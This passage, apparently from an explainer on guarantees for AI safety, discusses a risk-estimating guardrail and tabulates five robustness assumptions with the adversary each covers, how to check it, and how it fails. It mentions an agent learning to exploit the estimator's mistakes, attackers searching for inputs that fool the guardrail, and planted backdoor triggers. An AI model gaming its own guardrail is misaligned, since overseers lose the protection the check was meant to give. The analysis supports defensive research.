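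To protect a real AI system this way, developers would need fast approximations for huge numbers of theories and would have to allow for errors in those approximations. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to exploit mistakes in the risk estimator. An attacker could then search for inputs that fool the guardrail, as attackers now do with the model.

The table compares the five assumptions.

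| Assumption | Adversary covered | Check available | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Someone who makes a small change to a certified input | Run the model on noisy copies of that input | The attacker sends a different input, or a backdoor corrupts the whole neighbourhood |
| An equation for the right answers | Anyone who chooses the input, including someone who planted a trigger | Test the equation on random inputs and compare some results with known answers | The task has no such equation |
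| A limited class of functions | Someone who plants a backdoor with a random trigger | A proof about the model; test results aren't enough | The attacker picks the trigger, or the class is too large |
| A regular tail | Someone who draws many more prompts from the tested source | Forecast the results of a larger sample, then run it | The worst failures are of a kind that leaves no trace in the sample |
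| A prior that contains the truth | Anyone who chooses the situation | Compare predictions with new data, which can expose a bad list but can't prove a good one | The true theory isn't on the list, or the guardrail blocks nearly everything |
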